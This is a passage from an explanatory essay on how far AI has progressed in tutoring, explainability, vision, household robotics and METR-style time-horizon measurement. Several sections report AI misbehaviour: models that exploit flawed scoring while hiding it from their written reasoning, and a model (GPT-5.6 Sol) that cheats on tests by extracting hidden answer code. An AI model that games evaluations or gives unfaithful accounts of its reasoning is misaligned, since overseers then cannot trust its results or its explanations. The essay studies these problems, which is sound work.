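With language models, tutoring programs are no longer limited to prepared lessons, and controlled trials have begun to measure how much students learn from them. In a trial published in 2025, Gregory Kestin and colleagues had 194 students in a Harvard physics course learn one topic from an AI tutor at home and another in a well-designed interactive class. The students learned more from the tutor, with an estimated effect size of 0.73 to 1.3, and typically in less time. The test came immediately after the lesson,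 so the trial does not show how much they remembered later.

In a World Bank study in Nigeria, also from 2025, six weeks of after-school sessions with a chatbot and a supervising teacher had an effect of 0.23 on English scores. The comparison group had no extra sessions, so some of that gain may have come from the additional time. The Harvard trial is more impressive because it compared the tutor with a stronger alternative and students still did better with the tutor, though those students were unusually able and motivated.

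Access to a chatbot can also harm learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey help with mathematics exercises. An ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but when the students who had used it later took an exam without it, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it, apparently because they had been copying answers. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm.

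So a program can answer a pupil's questions very well and still be a bad teacher. The capable versions in these trials depended on teachers and researchers deciding beforehand what the program should hold back. None of the three trials compared a chatbot with a good human tutor over a school year, which a fair score for the broad goal would require. The trials also used models from 2023 and 2024, because running and publishing a trial takes longer than releasing a new model.

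Even so, Hall's estimate is useless as a forecast. Extrapolating her answer gives less than 2% progress by now, and a tutor that can discuss nearly any school subject and has produced measurable gains in controlled trials must be well beyond that. The original job also included keeping a reluctant pupil working for months, and this is where there is least evidence of progress.

### Explanations that people can understand

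Thore Husfeldt's subfield had early success with programs that could explain their reasoning, an ability that was lost with later methods. MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, used hand-written rules to identify infections. If it asked whether a patient had a certain symptom, the doctor could ask why, and the program would display the rule it was applying. That explanation was faithful, meaning it described how the program really reached its conclusion, but it could be hard to follow and left out the medical reasons behind the rule.

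Neural networks have no such list of rules, and by 2017, when Husfeldt gave his answer, explaining their decisions had become a research problem of its own. Language models now write clear explanations of almost anything, at whatever level the reader requests. If the goal is explanations that people can understand, progress has been dramatic.

A model's written reasoning is not always faithful to how it reached its answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. In the other cases, the model gave a plausible argument that left out the hint.

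The researchers also trained models in situations where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw nearly every time, but in most of these situations they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. The researchers designed both tests to tempt the models, so the percentages don't apply to everyday explanations. The percentages also describe models from early 2025, which their makers have since replaced. Still, the tests show that a convincing explanation can be false and that a reader can't tell from the text alone.

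People's explanations of their own choices aren't always faithful either. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none gave its position as a reason, and many praised its quality. Human-level explanation therefore can't mean complete faithfulness. But a doctor checking a diagnosis needs a more faithful explanation than the shoppers gave, and by that stricter standard MYCIN's dull list of rules is still ahead.

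## How far have the vision and robotics subfields of the 1990s come?

Two of Hanson's respondents worked on robots. Aaron Dollar said in 2014 that robotic grasping had covered less than 1% of the distance to human level in twenty years, and Jeff Legault said in 2016 that robotics had covered 5%. At a constant pace, grasping would now be less than 2% of the way there and would reach human level after 3990, while robotics would be about 8% of the way and would reach it in 2396. Both men had noticed that progress was getting faster, so they might not have accepted these dates.

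The survey has no figure for computer vision, since Timothy Meese's 5% was about research on human sight. (The median is 5% with or without his answer.)

### Recognising what is in a picture

Vision researchers in the 1990s worked on reading handwriting, recognising faces and everyday objects, tracking moving things, and reconstructing the three-dimensional shape of a scene from flat images. Face recognition has one of the longest official records of progress. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared the best programs from different years, each set to wrongly accept a stranger once in 1,000 comparisons. They failed to recognise the right person 79% of the time in 1993, 54% in 1997, 20% in 2002 and 1% in 2006. Part of the last drop came from better photographs rather than better programs.

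Recognising objects of every kind took longer. In the ImageNet contest, programs learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and only a photograph with five wrong guesses counted as an error. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up had 26.2%, about the same as the previous year's winner.

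Two years later the researcher Andrej Karpathy practised on the categories and got about 5% wrong, so AlexNet had closed about half of the gap to him in one year. A Microsoft network passed him in 2015 with an error rate of 3.6%. Human level is an odd standard here, because more than 100 of the categories are dog breeds, and most people don't know that many.

Programs have since moved from naming objects to answering questions about whole scenes. Stanford HAI reports that the best models have reached or approached the human score on MMMU, a set of university-level questions about diagrams, charts and photographs. But on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, the best model in early 2026 was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

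One possible reason models misread clocks is that reading a clock takes more precise geometry than recognising one. The minute hand moves 6 degrees a minute and the hour hand half a degree, so a reader has to tell the hands apart and judge two angles. At half past three the hour hand is midway between 3 and 4, and a model that mistakes it for the minute hand will be hours off. Training data may also play a part, since advertisements usually show watches set to about ten past ten.

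Most of the vision problems of the 1990s, including recognizing print, faces and common objects, are solved by ordinary human standards. Exact spatial judgement is the weakest area, and robots need it more than chatbots do.

### Why it is hard to pick things up

Two fingers pressing on opposite sides of a glass hold it up only by friction. If each finger presses with force N, the glass stays in place when

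2μN ≥ mg,

where mg is its weight and μ measures how well the surfaces grip. A 300-gram glass weighs about 2.9 newtons. If it is dry and μ is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 2.9 newtons. If it is wet and μ is 0.2, the minimum rises to 7.4 newtons, which might crush a paper cup. A camera can measure neither the weight nor the friction. People sense a slip through their fingertips and tighten their grip, but many robot hands have little or no sense of touch.

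The robot also can't see the back of the object, and the object may roll away when a finger touches it. A towel changes shape as well. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

One of the field's old goals was bin picking, or taking parts out of a jumbled pile. In 1984 Berthold Horn and Katsushi Ikeuchi described a robot that could do this with doughnut-shaped parts. Amazon's Vulcan robot now handles a wide variety of warehouse goods, from books to bags of sweets, at close to human speed, and calls a person when it gets stuck. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems are over 99% reliable, so a progress estimate of under 2% would be absurd for bin picking.

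Robots are still unreliable at finer work. When the company Physical Intelligence tested its robots on demanding tasks, such as unlocking a door with a key, they succeeded about 52% of the time on average. The robot with the key was about five times slower than a person, and nobody showed that it could open a different lock. As of February 2026, no robot had tried to connect the cables inside a computer case, and robots had completed only some of the steps in assembling IKEA furniture.

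### Learning from demonstrations

Factory robots mostly repeat programmed movements. To teach a robot a chore, an operator usually steers it by remote control many times while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and operator's commands. A neural network then learns to predict the commands from the images and positions. Developers now usually start with a network that has already learned from large collections of pictures and text, and call the result a vision-language-action model.

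The network predicts a short sequence of movements, the robot carries out some of it, and the cameras capture the scene again. In *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), each sequence covers about two seconds. Small errors can add up and take the robot into positions that no operator demonstrated.

The same view can also require different actions. A robot facing an open, empty microwave may need to put the popcorn in, or may have just taken it out. One remedy is to tell the network which stage of the task it has reached. Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025), in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, did this in the program that won the first BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in household chores. They defined the stages by dividing each demonstration into equal slices of time, but people work at different speeds. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One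 Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, later found that on average only half of a slice belonged to its most common step, and switched to stages based on what the operator was doing.

### Where the 12% comes from

Stanford HAI says in its highlights for 2026 that robots succeed in only 12% of real household tasks. According to a later page of the same report, the figure comes from the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which took place in a simulator, not in people's homes. The tasks were real only in that the organisers chose chores people had said they wanted robots to do.

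The winning program controlled a simulated robot with wheels and two arms. It had ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, in set-ups that the organisers had kept secret, and succeeded in 62 of the 500 attempts (12.4%). With partial credit, it scored 26%. According to Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge*, the winners' own account, the program had almost solved some tasks and failed all ten attempts at others.

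*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) repeats the 12% as a result on real household tasks and plots it next to a human score of 100%. The paper explains under the chart that the 100% is assumed because people do such chores routinely.

The 12% is not even a rough estimate of how the program would perform in real homes. The program had the large advantage of training in the same simulator that tested it, with 200 demonstrations of each task. Simulated contact can also behave oddly, which may have hurt its performance.

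The figure is also out of date. Results of the second contest came out in November 2026:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 100 |
| Simulated homes | 3 | 7 |
| Time limit, compared with the average human demonstration | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Attempts in the final test | 500 | 2,000 |
| Best share of attempts completed | 12.4% | 48.2% |
| Best score with partial credit | 26% | 68% |

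The new tasks may have been somewhat easier, but that doesn't explain the jump. He and colleagues, who came second with 41.2%, reported completing 38.1% of attempts at the 50 old tasks on the public set-ups. On Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* for 2025, the best public result among the top four teams was 14.4%, and those teams had more time.

A rise in the success rate for whole tasks exaggerates how much each step improved. Suppose a chore has 20 steps that succeed or fail independently. A robot that completes 12.4% of chores gets each step right 90.1% of the time, and one that completes 48.2% gets each step right 96.4% of the time. The error rate per step fell from about 10% to under 4%, which is still fast for one year. But to complete 99% of chores, the robot would have to get each step right 99.95% of the time.

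Better models and longer training both seem to have helped. He et al. switched to a "world action model", which predicts what the cameras will see next as well as what the robot should do. It scored 59% on the 50 old tasks, with partial credit. Larchenko et al. kept their 2025 design and mainly trained it for longer, and their score on those tasks rose from 26% to 37%. The two teams differed in other ways, so the gap between 37% and 59% doesn't show exactly how much the new design helped.

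Some of the highest figures from the contest rely on results selected after the runs. For the 79.5% success rate they mention, He and colleagues kept the best result for each set-up from many runs, and they call the figure an optimistic upper bound. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives 45.4% for a system called A²-MEAS, based on its developers' own records on the public set-ups. In the official test on secret set-ups, the entry under that name completed 32.0%. The versions may have differed, but the official result is safer to use.

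General-purpose language models can also control the simulated robot. He et al. cite a system in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, completed 37% of the 100 tasks, with one attempt at each. Preparation and execution took over 400 minutes per task on average, compared with about six minutes for the human demonstrations. A simulation can be paused while the model computes, but some physical tasks, such as cooking on a hot stove, don't allow such delays.

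### Unfamiliar objects in real homes

The strongest evidence from real homes comes from a test that the robot maker Figure published in September 2026. Figure rented 30 houses and flats around San Francisco and tested whether its Helix 2.5 model could put away toys, make a bed and fold towels. The robot completed 237 of 420 attempts (56%) in a blind evaluation, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026).

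According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, the robot passed only if it put away all 13 to 15 toys without a person having to step in for safety, and it got no partial credit. A robot that handles each toy correctly 96% of the time would clear a room of 14 toys only 56% of the time.

Figure had collected no data in these homes, and the toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot, but it had practised the three chores elsewhere. The test therefore measures whether a learned skill carries over to a new place, not whether a robot can work out a new chore. Figure also chose the chores and ran the test itself. Even so, 56% in unfamiliar homes is well above what one would expect by now from Dollar's estimate.

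Other results depend heavily on the object. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's robots successfully folded 95% of T-shirts and shorts but 75% of harder items such as jeans. A later model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Cooking is much less advanced. Robots have grilled meat and made a sandwich, but as of February 2026 none had made a complete pasta dish or learned a new recipe from a few demonstrations.

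Companies have begun to sell the idea of household robots anyway. In October 2026, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reported on a San Francisco company betting on humanoid robots for home cleaning. At a trade fair in Wuzhen the next month, a robot dog could not demonstrate how it finds lost objects because the crowd got in the way (龚, 2026, *居家机器人，何时进家门？*).

### Getting from place to place

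Robot navigation has come much further. A contest at the 1992 AAAI conference in San Jose required robots to cross an arena of cardboard boxes without hitting anything, find ten poles, and then visit three of them in a given order. In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of the way from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while two researchers worked the accelerator and brakes.

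By late 2025 Waymo's driverless taxis were making about 450,000 trips a week in five US cities, according to Stanford HAI. Waymo's Chinese competitor Apollo Go provided about 11 million rides that year. Both services run mostly where the weather is good, and people can take over remotely if necessary. Other robots deliver meals and inspect underwater pipelines.

The 8% implied by Legault's answer is therefore far too low for navigation, which machines do commercially, and too low for manipulation in warehouses. It is harder to dismiss for a robot that could do most of what a person does with their hands in an ordinary house, because most of those tasks have no test and many have never been tried.

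### Moravec's observation

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts fairly easily, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He attributed this to evolution, since our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, while abstract reasoning is recent. Seeing and moving feel easy to us only because the brain handles them mostly unconsciously.

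Here is how the observation has held up:

| Task | For most people | For machines |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | Very hard | Gold-medal score in 2025 |
| Naming objects in photographs | Easy | Human level on ImageNet in 2015 |
| Driving in a city | Fairly easy after lessons | Commercial service in some cities |
| Reading an analogue clock | Easy | Right about half the time in early 2026 |
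| Tidying up, making beds and folding towels in a strange home | Easy | 56% of attempts in September 2026 |

Household chores fit the observation very well, since a machine won gold at a mathematics olympiad before any could reliably make a bed in an unfamiliar home. Object recognition fits less well. It is also an ancient ability, but machines matched people at it on ImageNet ten years before they won olympiad gold. Reading clocks fits the observation but not the evolutionary explanation, because clocks are far too recent for evolution to have prepared us to read them.

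Moravec's observation is also memorable because its examples are surprising. Chatting about the weather is easy for both people and chatbots, so it isn't cited as a paradox. To test the observation properly, researchers would have to choose tasks without knowing how machines do on them, then compare how hard the tasks are for people and for machines. On the evidence here, the observation is useful as a warning against judging how hard a task is for machines by how much effort it takes people, but not as a forecast of which subfield will be slow.

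### Why physical skills have lagged

Stanford HAI considers data the biggest constraint on robots, and this explanation has the best support. Language models learned from text that people had already put on the internet, but someone has to record robot movements specifically for training. Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026) offered 20,000 demonstrations totalling 1,950 hours. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper learned from about 350 times as many hours of recordings.

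Figure tested how much data matters by training two versions of its model with the same design and the same demonstrations of the three chores. One version was first trained on Index, a huge collection of recordings of people doing physical tasks. It succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 9% for the version without Index. The improvement is striking because human recordings don't contain commands for a robot's joints. Figure says Index grows by 35 minutes of recordings every second. At that rate, it takes just under an hour to add as many hours of recordings as the whole BEHAVIOR collection contains.

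Trials are also slow. A real robot makes one attempt at a time, and a person has to reset the toys after each one. Simulation helps less than one might expect. Testing a program on ten set-ups of each of the 100 BEHAVIOR tasks takes up to 146 hours of simulated time. Larchenko and colleagues could run six simulators on one graphics processor, but together they ran only somewhat faster than real time.

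Simpler simulations run much faster. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes training the system's whole-body controller in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once, then using it directly on real robots. This works less well for towels and other soft objects, because simulators reproduce contact with them poorly. That fits the pattern of fast progress in moving around and slow progress in handling objects.

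The demand for reliability explains another part of the lag in robotics. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer and ask again, but a robot that drops a glass near a child has done damage. Robots therefore have to be more reliable in homes than in laboratories, which delays products. This demand can't explain why robots fail nearly half of their attempts at chores in tests, where nobody requires a 99% success rate.

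The robot's body matters too. Figure's newest robot has cameras in its palms and touch sensors in its fingertips, which should help with slippery glasses. But people completed the BEHAVIOR tasks by steering the same simulated robot with its simple grippers, so the main limit there, at least, is the program that controls the robot.

Lack of money is a weaker explanation today than it may have been in the 1990s. Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing for Helix, and Rivière and Denain put the market for industrial robots at about $40 billion. Most of that market is for machines that do fixed, repetitive jobs such as welding. Manufacturers have arranged their factories around these machines, and a company whose robot welds the same joint thousands of times has little reason to pay for one that can also do other tasks, such as folding towels.

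## Has progress recently sped up in every domain or only in some?

The best success rate in the BEHAVIOR contest for simulated household robots almost quadrupled between 2025 and 2026, but two contests can't show whether the pace is changing. Software and mathematics have many more measurements. The best known are METR's time-horizon estimates for language models.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

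To estimate a system's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, METR first needs to know how long each task takes people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) The AI system then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

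ln(p / (1 − p)) = β (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β measures how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon.

On METR's tasks β averages roughly 0.6, which means that the odds of failure rise by a factor of about 1.8 each time the task doubles in length. For a system with a one-hour horizon, the curve gives these chances:

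| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

The same system would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its results were uneven across tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

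The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions, and a program scores most of them. The people METR timed were new to the projects, so a two-hour task might take a new employee two hours but someone familiar with the project much less.

### Nine benchmarks in July 2025

METR's first study, in March 2025, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That July, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared nine existing benchmarks to see whether other kinds of task followed a similar trend.

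| Domain | Time horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and contest mathematics | Roughly 50–200 minutes | Doubling every 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by time between failures | 0.6 doublings a year |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | – |

The differences in growth are much larger than they look. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows 512-fold in three years, while one that doubles 0.6 times a year grows about 3.5-fold. Computer use had a shorter horizon, but it was not growing more slowly. At one doubling every four months, a horizon 50 times shorter is less than two years behind.

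Many of these estimates are rough. For some benchmarks METR had only each model's overall score, so it assumed a β of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that score. It also had to estimate many of the human times. For one set of mathematics problems, the researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself. When METR tried the overall-score method on its own tasks, the horizons were within a factor of two of the originals and usually within 25%.

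The method didn't suit video questions, because questions about longer videos were only slightly harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of what the model can do.

METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential. On this scale, though, progress accelerates only if the doubling time gets shorter, and in steady exponential growth it stays constant.

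### What has changed since then

The levels in the table are now far out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The model also scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. That score can't be converted into a horizon without knowing how long the tasks take humans, so it doesn't show whether computer use has caught up with software.

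For software, METR replaced its 170 tasks with a revised set of 228 in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives the doubling times under both:

| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both columns show acceleration, since the doubling time is shorter when the starting point is more recent. But changing the tasks also shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although none of these models had changed.

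*METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post on the new figures, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing.

The slowdown had not arrived by November, when METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which makes it grow about tenfold a year. That doubling time is about 110 days, slightly longer than the 89 days in the January table. The tasks differ, so this isn't evidence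 of a slowdown, but it doesn't suggest a further speed-up in 2026 either.

A different measure does suggest a speedup. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) This estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

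### Why horizons above 16 hours are unreliable

Since May 2026, METR has warned on its time horizons page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its 228 tasks. Only five of those tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so longer horizons depend on extending the curve past nearly all of the data. The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

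METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the expanded set "nearly saturated". In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that month, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model before it. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. R&D World reports three possible horizons, depending on how METR treats such attempts:

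- 11.3 hours if they count as failures;
- 71 hours if METR leaves them out, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours;
- over 270 hours if they count as successes.

METR did not consider any of the three measurements robust. The estimate of a working week in November comes from the newer tasks, but most of the times given for humans to complete those tasks are estimates too.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

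In April 2026 Epoch AI tested for acceleration on four measures: its Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a constant doubling time would appear as a straight line.

Researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, meaning steady progress. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. A third allowed one bend, wherever it best fit the data. The remaining five curved upwards, some more steeply than others, and the most extreme would reach infinity at a definite date.

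A flexible curve can match past data closely and still be useless for forecasting. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve only to earlier models and measured how well it predicted later ones. It then added the next model to the fitted data and repeated the test. The main score was the average error over the following six months, a period the researchers had chosen in advance.

The pair of lines did best overall on the first three measures. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML, the single straight line did best.

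Hindsight probably helped the pair of lines, because everyone knew by April 2026 that reasoning models had succeeded. But several of the smooth upward curves also predicted well, and they don't depend on knowing when reasoning models arrived, so the acceleration is more credible than any particular estimate of its size. "Reasoning" is also a convenient label for a group of changes. Epoch AI points out that developers made several at about the same time, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer.

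WeirdML is a weak counterexample. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions developers have not focused on in training. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a speed-up could easily have gone undetected.

### Are gains fastest where a computer can check the answer?

The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI suggests this is because reinforcement learning needs a way to tell when the model has succeeded. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the correct one, or run tests on code, millions of times at little cost. Nobody can check the choice of a research project this way, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good.

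If this explanation is right, models should do worse on tasks that need a human judge. Most of the evidence from 2026 fits this prediction. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI tests for METR's researchers to use, and the staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a test of conceptual reasoning similar to one METR (2026) had given Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Mythos 5 had surpassed METR's hardest software tasks, but on an open-ended research problem it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

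Tests on ordinary office work point the same way. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's index. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured its agents' work on its own research. Newsroom America reports that the agents did worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks.

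Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap. According to Faisal, he estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives roughly nine and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

Much of that gap could come from tasks that nobody could do as written. Suppose 15% of real requests are impossible because a file is missing or the instructions contradict each other. A model then has to succeed on 94% of the possible requests to reach 80% overall. With a β of 0.6, this alone cuts the 80% horizon by a factor of about five. If 19% were impossible, that would explain the whole factor of 33. So Naam's ratios are weak evidence of how much harder real work is for models, unless we know how many of the requests were possible.

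These results all measure the level of ability, but the explanation is about speed, where the evidence is thinner and more mixed. A year ago METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, and Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar", so models are also improving at a task that no program can score. Naam argues that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations, but four months is a short period.

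The explanation also predicts that progress should speed up wherever a program can check the answer, but this is not always true. WeirdML has automatic scoring and showed no acceleration. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly play the board game Earthborne Rangers. The game has definite rules, yet as of July the models showed little sign of learning from earlier games. Self-driving is also hard to fit to this explanation, because people can count how often a car needs help, but each trial takes place on a real road at the speed of traffic.

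A better version of the explanation is that progress speeds up where developers can easily run huge numbers of trials and have a reason to do so. Automatic checking makes trials easier to run, but a domain also needs fast simulation and a developer who cares about it. Progress in general doesn't require automatic checking. Language models learned everyday common sense mainly from reading text, before reinforcement learning on checkable problems became so important.

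The speed of progress can also differ between checkable domains. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on an index of mathematics but 164 on the corresponding software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

Progress is also easier to observe in some domains than in others. Tasks that a computer can check are the easiest to use in both training and benchmarks. Even if progress had sped up equally in every domain, researchers would have found it first in mathematics and programming, because that is where they have the data. One result from METR partly avoids this problem, because the subject stays the same and only the way of judging changes. METR found that AI performance on software drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

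### How people choose benchmarks

METR suggested in its 2025 comparison that people may build benchmarks in domains where they expect progress within months. That would make sense, since a test on which every model scores zero for ten years can't be used to compare models. People also lose interest in a benchmark once it is saturated. The record of scores on a benchmark therefore typically starts shortly before they begin to rise quickly and stops soon after they level out. A collection of such records would show rapid progress almost everywhere, even if there had been little progress in many domains without benchmarks.

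A weakness of METR's sample is that it includes very few domains where models performed poorly, and almost nothing from management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

This kind of selection inflates the rate of progress in every period, so it does not by itself create acceleration. It could if developers began to train harder on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. The post *How to game the METR plot* argues that this is a real danger for time horizons. In 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, and METR's original set had only 14 tasks of that length. Many were cybersecurity contests or exercises in training machine-learning models, both of which AI companies had their own reasons to practise. The task descriptions were public, and solving one or two more tasks could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

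METR's newer tasks partly address this problem because they include work that is difficult to score automatically. Long coding projects also help. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, models rebuild whole programs, some with tens of thousands of lines of code. The best score by July 2026 was 56%, which left room to measure further improvement.

### How much of the trend comes from the curve?

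*How to game the METR plot* also claims that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. Its evidence is that each model's overall accuracy and a fixed β of 0.7 are enough to reproduce the trend, without data on which tasks the model solved.

A METR employee replied that quite different curves give the same trend. He thought the trend arose because the tasks are spread fairly evenly over a logarithmic scale of length and the models' raw scores have risen at a fairly constant rate. Another reader estimated horizons without assuming any overall curve and got a similar trend with wider margins of error. The critic then conceded that the choice of curve probably mattered little.

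As with other measures, the apparent speed of progress still depends heavily on the scale, in this case on how scores are converted to hours. A commenter noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on METR's tasks and GPT-5 about 70%, yet Opus 4.5 had roughly twice the time horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined this conversion using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

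This could have made progress look faster while models were passing through the easy range. GPT-4 (2023) had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) had one of about an hour. But the easy range can't explain the growth since then. Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling every 3.7 months in a range where longer tasks really are harder. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

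Errors in the human completion times seem to affect METR's time horizons more than their trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertain times and for people who had failed at a task, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be affected if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which has not been tested.

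### Too few years of data

To detect acceleration, a benchmark must cover several years of models without being too hard for the early ones or too easy for the recent ones. Epoch AI says the shortage of such benchmarks is the main limitation of its study, whose data start in 2022 at the earliest. METR's data go back to 2019, but METR did not run models from before 2023 on its revised tasks, so its seven-month doubling time still depends on the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

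There is good evidence, covering about three years, that progress in software and mathematics has sped up, but most other domains have no comparable record. METR's comparison shows slow improvement in self-driving up to 2025 and gives no later figure. The record for designing AI tests consists of two verbal ratings made a year apart. Matt Putz of METR told *MIT Technology Review* that tasks requiring judgement are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

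## What do lists of open problems show about progress in mathematics?

Progress in mathematics is easier to count than progress on tasks that require judgement, because mathematicians publish lists of open problems, precise questions that nobody has answered. Mathematics is also the clearest recent case of sudden acceleration in one domain. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sixteen months later, an AI system and a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem.

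### Three results from 2026

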